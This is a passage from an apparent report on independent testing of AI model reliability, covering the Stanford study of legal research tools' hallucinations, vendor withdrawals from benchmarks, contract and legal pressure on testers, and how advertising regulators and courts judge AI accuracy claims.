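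The number of questions a tester needs also depends on what the vendor has claimed. Forty questions are too few to rank two assistants whose error rates differ by five points. But if a vendor says its product never invents a court case, one invented case disproves the claim, even if the question was leading. Makers of legal research tools have come close to claiming this.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

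LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. In late 2023 and early 2024, both launched AI tools that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Each tool searches its company's legal database, and a model uses the documents found to write an answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) points out that neither company had published evidence for these claims.

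The team, mostly from Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before the main tests, so that nobody could accuse it of picking the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into the products by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support its claim, and they counted refusals and answers without sources as incomplete. A fourth marker, who had not discussed the work with the first three, re-marked 48 answers and agreed with their marks 85% of the time.

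The first results, released in May 2024, covered LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and checklists written by the company's lawyers, not the cases and statutes in Westlaw. It answered 18% of the questions accurately, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI.

Thomson Reuters objected, with good reason, that the researchers had tested the wrong product. Its *AI on Trial* explains that the company designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions that its guides do not cover, and that the researchers should have tested Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. According to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), the paper also used the results to challenge an executive's statement that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", although the executive had been talking about the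 Westlaw tool. Greg Lambert, of the law firm Jackson Walker, asked that tool one of the questions that Ask Practical Law AI had failed, which was why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the case that legalised same-sex marriage. The Westlaw tool correctly replied that she had not dissented.

Magesh and colleagues asked Thomson Reuters for access to the Westlaw tool three times, and the company refused each time. Thomson Reuters says it provided access in the days before publication, after the researchers offered it an advance look at the paper, but the researchers say access came after the first release. Either way, it came too late for the original tests, which ended on 22 April.

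LexisNexis told LawSites that the researchers had never contacted it, that they defined hallucination too broadly, and that it had released a better version in late April. It also claimed, in the headline of an article it published, that the Stanford study had found Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of its rival's product. LexisNexis was promoting a comparison with the wrong Thomson Reuters product while disputing the same study's finding about Lexis+ AI's hallucinations.

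LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" claim was true in the narrow sense that its links led to real documents. But when Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided. A lawyer who read "hallucination-free" as a promise about the answer would have been misled. The researchers were right to use the wider definition of hallucination, because a lawyer needs the source to support what the tool says.

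The researchers tested the Westlaw tool between 23 and 27 May 2024. These are the final results.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 17% |

Thomson Reuters objected that "Hallucination-Free?" had tested the wrong product, Ask Practical Law AI, instead of Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. When tested, the Westlaw tool was more accurate than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated almost twice as often. In one answer, it claimed that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. The sample was large enough to distinguish the Westlaw tool's hallucination rate from that of Lexis+ AI, since their 95% confidence intervals, about 27% to 40% and about 12% to 23% respectively,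 don't overlap.

Longer answers may explain part of the difference. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave Westlaw more chances to make a mistake. If Lexis+ AI's answers were 350 words long and had the same error rate per word, about 26% of them would contain an error. On that rough estimate, length accounts for a little over half of the difference.

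Thomson Reuters replied that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. Those tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a third settled disagreements. The company suggested that the Stanford questions included types its customers rarely or never ask. It did not explain how it graded incomplete answers. If it counted them as accurate, the comparable Stanford figure would be 67%, still about 23 points lower.

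The tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, though such questions may be rare in practice. Even if the Westlaw tool had hallucinated on all 22 of them, leaving them out would only lower its hallucination rate from 33% to 25%. Magesh and colleagues accept that their figures do not estimate the error rate across all legal questions, because only the vendors know what lawyers ask. They chose hard questions partly because the vendors had claimed to have solved hallucination. Thomson Reuters could settle the matter by having outside lawyers grade its tool's answers to a random sample of customers' questions, with clients' details removed, and publishing the grades.

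LexisNexis's point about its new version was also reasonable, and the final paper states that its results do not apply to that version. But a fair test of the new version would need new questions, because LexisNexis received all 202 of the original questions when the researchers typed them in.

### Vendors that decline or withdraw

Thomson Reuters also called for independent benchmarks of legal AI. Vals AI, the testing company that ran Claude Fable 5 on science questions, published one in February 2025. It compared legal AI tools with human lawyers on seven tasks, such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. Vendors could choose which tasks to enter. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, Thomson Reuters entered CoCounsel in four tasks, and the tool beat the lawyers on all four and had the highest average score across them. Artificial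 Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) quotes Vals AI as saying that LexisNexis's tool was "initially evaluated but withdrew" from the sections in the report.

The follow-up that October, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), tested legal research, the task on which the Westlaw tool had done badly at Stanford. Vals AI put 200 questions about US law to Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not enter and gave no reason, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). A third large vendor, vLex, agreed to take part, then withdrew before publication, saying the test was not designed for enterprise AI tools.

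vLex's criticism of the test may be a good one, but vLex could have made it before agreeing to take part. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Readers can't tell whether a vendor in that position disliked the method or its own score.

Letting vendors withdraw also makes the published scores too high. Suppose ten equally good tools deserve a score of 75, and chance varies their results with a standard deviation of 5 points. If every vendor scoring below 75 withdraws, about five remain, and their scores average 79. A buyer would overestimate the remaining tools and might wrongly conclude that the missing ones were worse.

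When vendors stay out from the start, the scores are not inflated in this way, but the ranking covers less of the market. Counsel Stack came first in October, but only among four products. In *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*, Thomson Reuters promotes CoCounsel's success at summarising documents. That result is genuine, but a lawyer choosing a research tool needs results from the research test, which the company did not enter.

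A tester can prevent most of this by closing withdrawals before anyone sees a score, and by listing every vendor that declined or withdrew, with dates. Testers can also buy the product as ordinary customers, as consumer bodies do. This works for ChatGPT or Gemini, but it would not have worked for the Westlaw tool at first, because Thomson Reuters sold it only to law firms.

### Contracts that forbid testing

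Some vendors use contracts to stop customers from publishing tests. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, reportedly tried to have DeWitt fired. Oracle then began forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its consent, which let it block only the unfavourable ones. Other database companies copied the term, now known as a "DeWitt clause".

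New York challenged a similar licence term used by Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software. In 1999 the magazine *Network World* published an unfavourable review of the company's firewall. The company demanded a retraction, citing its licence, which barred customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without its permission. The state's attorney general sued, and in January 2003 a court ordered the company to stop using the term. The court found the wording deceptive because customers might think that the law, and not just the company, restricted what they could publish.

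The ruling in *People v. Network Associates* depended on that wording, so it did not make all DeWitt clauses illegal. The federal Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 goes further and voids any term in a standard-form contract that stops people from publishing reviews or assessments of a product's performance. It does not protect a company that negotiated its own contract, as a large law firm or hospital might.

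The consumer terms that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025 had no DeWitt clause, which bans customers from publishing benchmark results without the vendor's permission. Both companies restricted automated use of their chat websites and barred customers from using the services to develop competing models. A consumer group typing in its questions by hand was unlikely to break these terms, but a researcher running thousands of scripted conversations could have lost their account. Amazon's cloud business, which sells access to models from several companies, has allowed customers to publish benchmarks if they include everything needed to repeat the test and let Amazon test their products in return. This rule is much better for readers than a ban because it makes results easier to check.

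A vendor's contract can also limit testing without mentioning benchmarks. LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated access, which is one reason Magesh and colleagues used only 202 questions. A vendor that imposes such a term has weak grounds for complaining that a sample is too small.

### Lawsuits against testers

A company that sues over a bad review in the United States must prove that the reviewer made a false statement of fact rather than expressing an opinion. Companies that courts treat as public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the reviewer knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it.

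The loudspeaker maker Bose tested this standard when it sued Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, over a 1970 review. The review had complained that the sound of individual instruments through Bose's speakers tended to wander "about the room". The trial judge found that the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers, and that the engineer responsible for the review must have known this. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled for the magazine because the engineer's inexact description of what he heard did not prove that he had lied. The decision protects testers who describe a real result clumsily, although it came 14 years after the review.

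Suzuki's case was more threatening. In 1988 *Consumer Reports* rated the Suzuki Samurai "not acceptable" because it tipped up in a test of sudden turns. Suzuki sued in 1996, alleging that the testers had rigged the result. The car had completed earlier runs without tipping before the testers changed the course. A federal appeals court held that a jury could find actual malice on this evidence, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The two sides settled in 2004 without payment. Consumers Union, the magazine's publisher, stood by its test but said it had never meant that the car rolled over easily in routine driving.

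A tester may have good reasons to change a test partway through, such as reproducing an accident that the first version missed, but needs to be able to show them if the product had already passed. Registering the questions and marking rules in advance, as Magesh and colleagues did, protects against unconscious bias and against the accusation that the tester changed the test to make the product fail.

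Courts also have to decide which parts of a rating are opinion. Consortium News, a left-leaning website, sued NewsGuard for defamation over its low ratings. A federal court dismissed the case in March 2025, holding that the ratings were protected editorial opinion, according to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). A grade for an assistant's overall trustworthiness would probably get similar protection, but a statement that it got 33 of 100 answers wrong is a factual claim, so the tester should keep the answers to support it.

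A vendor may contest a test result in court, as the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike did in February 2017. It tried to stop NSS Labs, a testing company, from publishing a report that included its Falcon product, arguing that the test was incomplete and that NSS Labs had obtained the software in breach of its terms. A judge refused to block the report, and NSS Labs published it with a poor rating for Falcon. CrowdStrike's customers waited more than two years for a correction. When the companies settled in 2019, NSS Labs withdrew the result and acknowledged that it was inaccurate, because the testing was incomplete, as CrowdStrike had argued, and Falcon's prevention features had not been properly switched on.

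NSS Labs had meanwhile sued three security companies, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, along with the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and testers. AMTSO had adopted a standard that asked testers to notify vendors and give them a chance to comment. NSS Labs alleged that the vendors had agreed to boycott testers who did not follow it. AMTSO replied that its standard was voluntary and made tests fairer. NSS Labs dropped the case in late 2019, before any court had decided whether there was a boycott, and closed the following year. The standard's requirements were reasonable, but vendors who help write the rules could also agree to shut out testers who refuse to follow them.

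### The Federal Trade Commission and NewsGuard

Governments can also pressure a rater. Advertisers use NewsGuard's ratings of news sites to decide where to advertise. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, demanded a wide range of NewsGuard's records, including those on its methods, customers and finances. In September the FTC approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on a condition that effectively stopped the merged company from using NewsGuard's ratings. MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* explains that agencies under terms like these may still follow a client's instructions.

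FTC chairman Ferguson defended the agency's demand to NewsGuard in March 2026 (*Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*). The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and ad agencies had illegally agreed to withhold advertising from certain publishers, using shared lists of sites considered unsafe for brands. NewsGuard's was one of 17 demands still outstanding, and the other recipients had not published the same journalism, which Ferguson took as evidence that the FTC was not punishing NewsGuard for its views. Staff had also narrowed the demand, and NewsGuard had not shown that the demand had changed what it published.

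The FTC has a legitimate interest in this subject, because an agreement among competing advertising agencies to boycott a publisher could be illegal even if every rating behind it was accurate. In the lawsuit it filed on 6 February 2026, NewsGuard argues that the investigation was a pretext. Ferguson had written in November 2024 that NewsGuard led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative media. NewsGuard also says that Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low rating, had urged the FTC to add the merger condition. By the time it sued, NewsGuard had handed over more than 41,000 pages. It put its legal costs at over 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

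The merger condition is harder to defend than the demand for records. An investigator needs documents to find out whether companies colluded, but the condition limits Omnicom's use of the ratings even when it acts alone. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, a commentary critical of the FTC, notes that the condition was not in the first draft of the merger order. A rater that loses customers this way has no chance to show that its ratings were right.

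In mid-April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demand, telling the court that settlements with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, had made the records unnecessary. Those settlements contain limits similar to Omnicom's, so NewsGuard argued that they had worsened the harm. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to suspend the merger condition because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard appealed immediately.

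Another court had been more receptive to a similar claim in August 2025, when a judge blocked the FTC's demand for records from Media Matters, a media watchdog, after finding that the agency was retaliating against it. The FTC withdrew that demand in April too, and the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that Media Matters accused the agency of trying to avoid losing on appeal.

A federal appeals court heard NewsGuard's case on 6 October 2026 (MediaPost, *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition*, 2026). The judges questioned its lawyer about what harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. At last report, the court had not ruled and the limits on the advertising groups remained in force. The dispute concerns NewsGuard's ratings of news sites, not its chatbot tests, but the company pays for both.

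### A fair procedure

Testers could avoid many of these disputes by giving vendors a fair hearing before publication. The first step is to tell each vendor which product, price tier and settings the tester plans to use, and ask whether any of them is wrong for the purpose. Testers could have given Thomson Reuters, for example, enough time to choose between providing the Westlaw tool and having its refusal reported. The notice should not reveal the questions, the accounts or the exact dates, because the vendor could use them to prepare for the test.

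After marking, the tester should show the vendor its product's errors on the questions about to be retired, with the correct answers and their sources. Google did not have the questions when it disputed its Common Sense Media rating.

Vendors will challenge only the marks that hurt them, which can make the corrected results less accurate than they look. Suppose an assistant gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. The markers miss 10 of those errors and wrongly fail 18 correct answers, so they report an error rate of 10.8%. If the vendor successfully challenges all 18, the rate falls to 9.0%, which is further from the true 10% than the original figure. Companies with more staff to check the marks would also gain more from appeals. To balance this, the tester should re-mark a random sample of each product's passed answers and use the results to adjust the scores.

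NewsGuard's procedure for news sites is a reasonable model for giving AI vendors a right of reply. NewsGuard shows publishers its findings before publication and includes their relevant comments alongside the rating. It says that more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after taking part. Two weeks would usually be enough for an AI vendor to reply. With a longer period, there is a risk that customers will no longer use the tested version by the time the results are published. The tester should publish the vendor's reply even if the tester disagrees with it.

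Some errors will surface only after publication. The tester should then correct the score and ranking on the original page, note the date, the old figure and the reason, and tell the news outlets that reported the first result. It should do the same for errors that raised a product's score, although no vendor is likely to report those.

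## How advertising bodies, regulators and courts rule on reliability claims

Besides disputing bad results, vendors advertise good ones. The bodies that police advertising decide what an ordinary buyer would understand from an advertisement, and whether the company had adequate evidence for that message, which lawyers call substantiation, when it published it. They do not try to find out which assistant is best.

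A company can therefore lose a case even if its claim was true. If a vendor advertises 95% accuracy without running a test, and someone later measures 96%, the vendor still had no evidence when it made the claim. A poor assistant can also stay within the rules if its maker promises only quick dinner ideas.

### How much evidence is enough

American advertisers must have a "reasonable basis" for factual claims. The National Advertising Division (NAD), which the advertising industry set up in 1971 to police itself, borrows this standard from the FTC. NAD's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) says that what counts as a reasonable basis depends on the type of product and claim, the benefit to consumers if the claim is true, the harm if it is false, how easily the company could get evidence, and how much evidence experts would expect. A claim that an assistant gives safe drug doses therefore needs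 far more support than a claim that it plans good parties.

NAD also expects tests to resemble ordinary use, and it does not let fine print contradict an advertisement's main message. A rival could use the fine-print rule against a chart like OpenAI's on ARC-AGI-3, where only a footnote disclosed that Astra had run with OpenAI's own harness. NAD reviewed even Microsoft's support pages because they were part of a website selling Copilot, so a launch page would probably count as advertising.

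### Boasts and measurable claims

Companies don't need evidence for "puffery", a boast too vague for anyone to check. The same words can be puffery in one advertisement and a factual claim in another. *The Ad Standard* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simpson Thacher, describes Capital One's complaint about JPMorgan Chase calling one of its credit cards the "most rewarding card". The National Advertising Division (NAD) ruled that the phrase was puffery on its own but needed evidence when Chase tied it to particular benefits. Chase had the evidence, but NAD told it to disclose the basis for the claim because Chase's analysis relied on so many assumptions.

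American courts make a similar distinction. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself, but became a misleading factual claim when Papa John's used it in advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost, because it had not proved that the slogan affected what people bought.

By this reasoning, "the world's smartest assistant" is probably puffery on a billboard but probably a factual claim above a table of benchmark scores. "Safest" is riskier for an advertiser even without a table, because many buyers would take it to mean that someone had compared the products.

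### Extra rules for comparisons

In the United States, a company can sue a competitor under the federal Lanham Act if the competitor's false or misleading advertising harms its business. Customers cannot use this law, though they can sue under state consumer laws. The suing company generally has to prove that the claim is false or misleading, and showing that the advertiser had no evidence is usually not enough. If the advertisement says that tests prove the claim, the suing company can win by showing that the tests do not prove it.

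The EU has stricter rules on what advertisers may compare. The products must meet the same need, and the comparison must be objective and cover features that are material, relevant, representative and verifiable. The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the British advertising industry's regulator, applies a similar code. In a 2006 case between the supermarkets Lidl and Colruyt, the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertiser need not include all the details behind a comparison in the advertisement, but must tell readers where and how to check them.

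A vendor that keeps its test questions private to avoid contamination would struggle to make its comparisons verifiable, as required, unless it published retired questions with both products' answers and marks. LexisNexis's claim that its tool gave accurate answers three times as often as its rival could also have broken the rule that compared products must meet the same need, because the rival product searched lawyers' guides instead of cases.

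### What NAD has decided about AI

NAD's May 2025 Microsoft decision is the closest it has come to ruling on a general assistant. Microsoft had advertised that 67%, 70% and 75% of Copilot users "say they are more productive" after six, ten and more than ten weeks. Its evidence was a survey of 885 business users. NAD found that the survey measured whether people felt more productive, but that the exact percentages and periods made the claim sound like a measurement of their work. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain its basis. This seems strict, since "say" did indicate a survey. Microsoft disagreed with NAD about the claim's wording but agreed to follow the recommendations.

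NAD allowed Microsoft to advertise that Copilot could summarise "large amounts of data" without mentioning its maximum of 80,000 words, because Microsoft's records showed that users rarely reached Copilot's limits. NAD also accepted product demonstrations as sufficient evidence that Copilot could summarise documents. It did not examine how often those summaries were wrong, so the decision does not help a buyer compare Copilot's accuracy with ChatGPT's.

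Two decisions on products for babies dealt with accuracy directly. Horizon Brands sold an "AI-powered" monitor that it said could detect laughing and crying. National Law Review's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* (2026) reports that the company's own tests showed about 89% accuracy for laughing and 78% for crying, and that detection worked only at certain distances with the baby in the frame. NAD accepted "AI-powered" but told Horizon to disclose the limits prominently and to stop implying that the monitor could ensure a baby's safety. Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines AI Claims* (2026) adds that NAD mentioned a limited sample and seemed concerned that it had not seen how Horizon tested motion detection.

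Dorel, which advertised that its bassinets used AI to "translate" cries, won on its claims before the National Advertising Division (NAD). Kelley Drye's *NAD Decision Provides Guidance On Substantiating AI Claims* (2026) reports that the system distinguished types of cry with about 92% accuracy, both before and after Dorel built it into the bassinets. NAD wrote that it looks at a model's training data, its performance on new data, and whether it performs in "the product being sold". Many vendors of AI assistants would find it difficult to show the last of these, because they test their models through the API or in a research environment.

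In August 2026, NAD rejected the word "proven" in SafelyYou's claim that its system for detecting falls in care homes was "proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs", because the company's evidence did not establish cause. According to Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, that evidence included more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 communities over five years. But the data showed only that falls were less common where homes used the system, and the company's own report warned that "no causal attribution" was possible. Homes that buy such a system may also hire more staff, for instance, which could also reduce falls.

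NAD did accept the claim that the system reduces falls by 40% "in the senior living communities we serve". Kilpatrick presents this as a lesson in writing narrow claims, but the wording limits only where the claim applies. "Reduces" still implies that the system caused the improvement, so a careful reader could object to the accepted claim for the same reason as the rejected one.

### Regulators' cases: Workado, Pieces and DeepSeek

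The FTC's clearest case on an accuracy figure involved Workado, which advertised over 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that the company had trained or tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, although customers mostly submitted marketing material. On non-academic AI-generated text, the model was right about 53% of the time.

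In the FTC's April 2025 announcement, an official said Workado's tool "did no better than a coin toss". That may be unfair if the 53% covers only texts written by AI, because a tool that detected 53% of those and never flagged human writing would be much more useful than a coin. But 53% is still far below 98%, and Workado's customers had no way of knowing that the 98% figure did not apply to their kind of text.

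The settlement bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of its AI detectors without reliable evidence. The company must keep the evidence, describe it on its website within a day of making a claim, and email customers about the settlement. The terms include no fine, but each later violation could cost the company up to $53,088.

A Texas settlement concerned a claim that was harder to check. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a tool that summarises patients' conditions and treatment, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one per 100,000. When the Texas Attorney General (2024) announced the settlement, he called the company's figures "likely inaccurate" but gave no corrected rate. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it denied any wrongdoing and believed it had stated its rate accurately.

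The claim's meaning depends on whether Pieces was counting severe errors per statement or per summary. If a summary contains 50 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements means one in every 2,000 summaries, 50 times the rate if the claim refers to summaries. Supporting the stricter, per-summary claim would take about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, but checking 300,000 of them at ten minutes each would take about 30 people a year.

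Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the settlement requires Pieces either to disclose clearly what its figures mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. An audit would be more useful to hospitals, because a clearly defined figure can still be wrong.

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, objected to a missing warning from DeepSeek rather than a false reliability figure. DeepSeek had told users in English that its answers were "for reference only", but gave no Italian version. The authority regards information about hallucinations as essential to choosing between competing assistants, according to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*.

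In December 2025 the Italian Competition Authority closed its case against DeepSeek in return for commitments. *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, from GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, lists these as a permanent banner in Italian telling users to verify answers, another banner for legal, medical and financial questions, translated terms, and technical work to reduce hallucinations. DeepSeek had 90 days to comply. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced in April that it had also secured commitments from Mistral and NOVA AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots. It made no finding that any of the three had broken the law.

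The banners may stop some people from trusting an answer blindly, but they do little to help people choose between assistants, which is the choice the authority wanted to protect. DeepSeek and Mistral now both warn users that their assistants can be wrong, but neither company has to say in the warning how often that happens.

### The Rytr reversal and the FTC's new investigation

In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company with an AI writing tool. The order had banned Rytr from offering a service that generates reviews, because customers could use it to write fake ones. Simpson Thacher reports that the FTC found the alleged facts did not amount to a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Unlike the Workado case, which was about a company's claims for its own product, the Rytr case was about what customers might do with a tool. The FTC approved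 the final Workado order only four months before it dropped Rytr's, so vendors should not read the reversal as permission to exaggerate.

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena it had also used against NewsGuard. The demands concern possible consumer protection violations and are part of an investigation that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC also planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations.

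On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, though the FTC did not name them. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

The FTC could use the marketing materials it requested to compare what the companies told customers about safety with their records, which no outside tester can do. But the known demands focus on safety incidents, and nothing public suggests that the FTC is checking how often Claude or ChatGPT gets facts wrong. A demand for documents is also not a finding that either company misled anyone. A group of state attorneys general went further and sued OpenAI, also on 14 October, alleging that it misled users about its chatbot's safety.

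### Why rival AI makers seldom challenge each other

Competitors brought 106 of the 143 cases NAD closed in 2025, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). The report lists 17 telecoms cases, not counting follow-ups, all brought by one company against another, but none between makers of AI assistants. The closest was a complaint by Prenuvo, which sells full-body MRI scans, against its competitor Ezra AI. The National Law Review points out that NAD opened its cases about AI claims itself.

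The list covers only one forum and one year, so it cannot rule out disputes elsewhere, but lawsuits between makers of general assistants over words like "most accurate" or "safest" also appear to be rare. One reason is that a judge may dismiss a word like "smartest" as puffery. Another is that vendors tend to make detailed comparisons in benchmark tables that name the test and settings, which gives a rival less to challenge as false.

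A challenge could also backfire, because in court the challenger might have to hand over its internal test results, including those it chose not to publish. Even a successful challenge may achieve little, since a rival's claim to first place may be out of date once the next model is released. A telecoms company's claim about coverage or price can run for much longer, so it is more often worth challenging.

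### A worked example: "30% fewer errors than its leading rival"

Suppose a vendor advertises that its assistant "makes 30% fewer errors than its leading rival". A buyer would probably take this to mean that the app on sale today gets everyday questions wrong 30% less often than the current version of the best-known competitor. To support that reading, the vendor would need to test both apps in the same weeks, at comparable price tiers and on the same questions, with markers who did not know which assistant had written each answer.

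It would also have to account for refusals. In the earlier example of two assistants facing 100 questions, A got 40 wrong and B got 10 wrong, but B declined 40 questions and gave fewer right answers than A. B's maker could truthfully advertise 75% fewer errors, but the advertisement could still mislead if it left out the refusals, because customers might assume that B had answered as many questions as A.

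The precision of a reliability claim also depends on the number of questions tested. If the rival gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and the vendor gets 70 wrong, with 40 of those errors on the same questions, the measured reduction is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to 44%. The vendor can be confident that it makes fewer errors, but not that the true reduction is close to 30%. Narrowing the interval to 25–35% would take nearly 10,000 questions, or roughly 13,000 hours of writing and marking at the rates assumed for a consumer body. No forum has set a required interval for such claims.

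The forums would then differ over who has to prove what.

| Forum | Burden of proof | Particular evidence for this claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NAD | The vendor must show a reasonable basis | The full test report, and proof that the tested versions match the apps on sale |
| FTC | The FTC must show that the claim misleads or lacked a reasonable basis | The vendor's internal records, including unfavourable tests it did not publish |
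| US court, under the Lanham Act | The rival must prove that the claim is false or misleading and harmful to its business | The rival's own test of both apps, and usually a survey of buyers if the claim is misleading but not literally false |
| ASA, in the UK | The vendor must have held documentary evidence before publishing | The same report, plus directions that let readers identify the rival and check the comparison |
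| EU courts and authorities | They can require the vendor to prove the claim at short notice | Test details that readers can check, such as the questions, answers and marks |

The vendor could much more easily support a narrower claim, such as "30% fewer errors than Gemini on 1,000 tax questions in September 2026". It would still need evidence if it bought a licence to display a test organisation's seal, because advertisers are responsible for every message that buyers reasonably take from an advertisement.

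### Whether a ruling arrives in time

NAD is cheaper than a court because the parties submit written evidence and do not have to search each other's files. Its fast track takes about 20 working days but is only for simple questions, which would exclude a comparison of two assistants' error rates. In December 2023 Google published a video that showed Gemini responding to voice and video prompts, and NAD asked whether it accurately showed Gemini's performance and speed. By the time the inquiry ended in September 2024, Google had released Gemini 1.5. Google agreed to unlist the video, so NAD never ruled on it (BBB National Programs, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video*, 2024).

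Kami Vision, which had advertised a fall detector with 99% accuracy, "meaning no more false alerts", also avoided a ruling by telling NAD during the inquiry that it no longer marketed the product (Mon (2026), in *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims*). Microsoft dropped five Copilot claims during an NAD inquiry, including "completing everyday tasks 29% faster". The withdrawals stopped the advertising, but customers who had already relied on it never learned whether the claims were true.

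NAD cannot force companies to take part, but it refers those that refuse or ignore its recommendations to government agencies and reports them to online platforms. The ASA cannot fine advertisers or seize their records, but it can rule against one that sends no evidence. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and American courts can order each side to hand over its files. These powers to obtain records matter most when a vendor has run ten tests and advertised the best one, because the other nine results exist only in its records.

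NAD also does not run its own tests. It caught SafelyYou's mistake by reading the company's report closely. But a report might not show that test questions had leaked into a vendor's training data, or that the vendor's model judge favoured its own style. A competitor could expose such problems by repeating the test, but no competitor has been involved in NAD's AI cases. The FTC's case against Workado did rely on independent testing. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing.

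But that case was slow. Its file number suggests that the FTC opened it in the 2023 financial year, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the final order to 28 August 2025. Four models led Artificial Analysis's factuality ranking within one year, so a ruling that took two years would come too late to help someone choosing between the current leaders. It can still restrain the company that made the claim. Workado's order generally lasts 20 years and covers any AI-detection product the company sells, including future ones.
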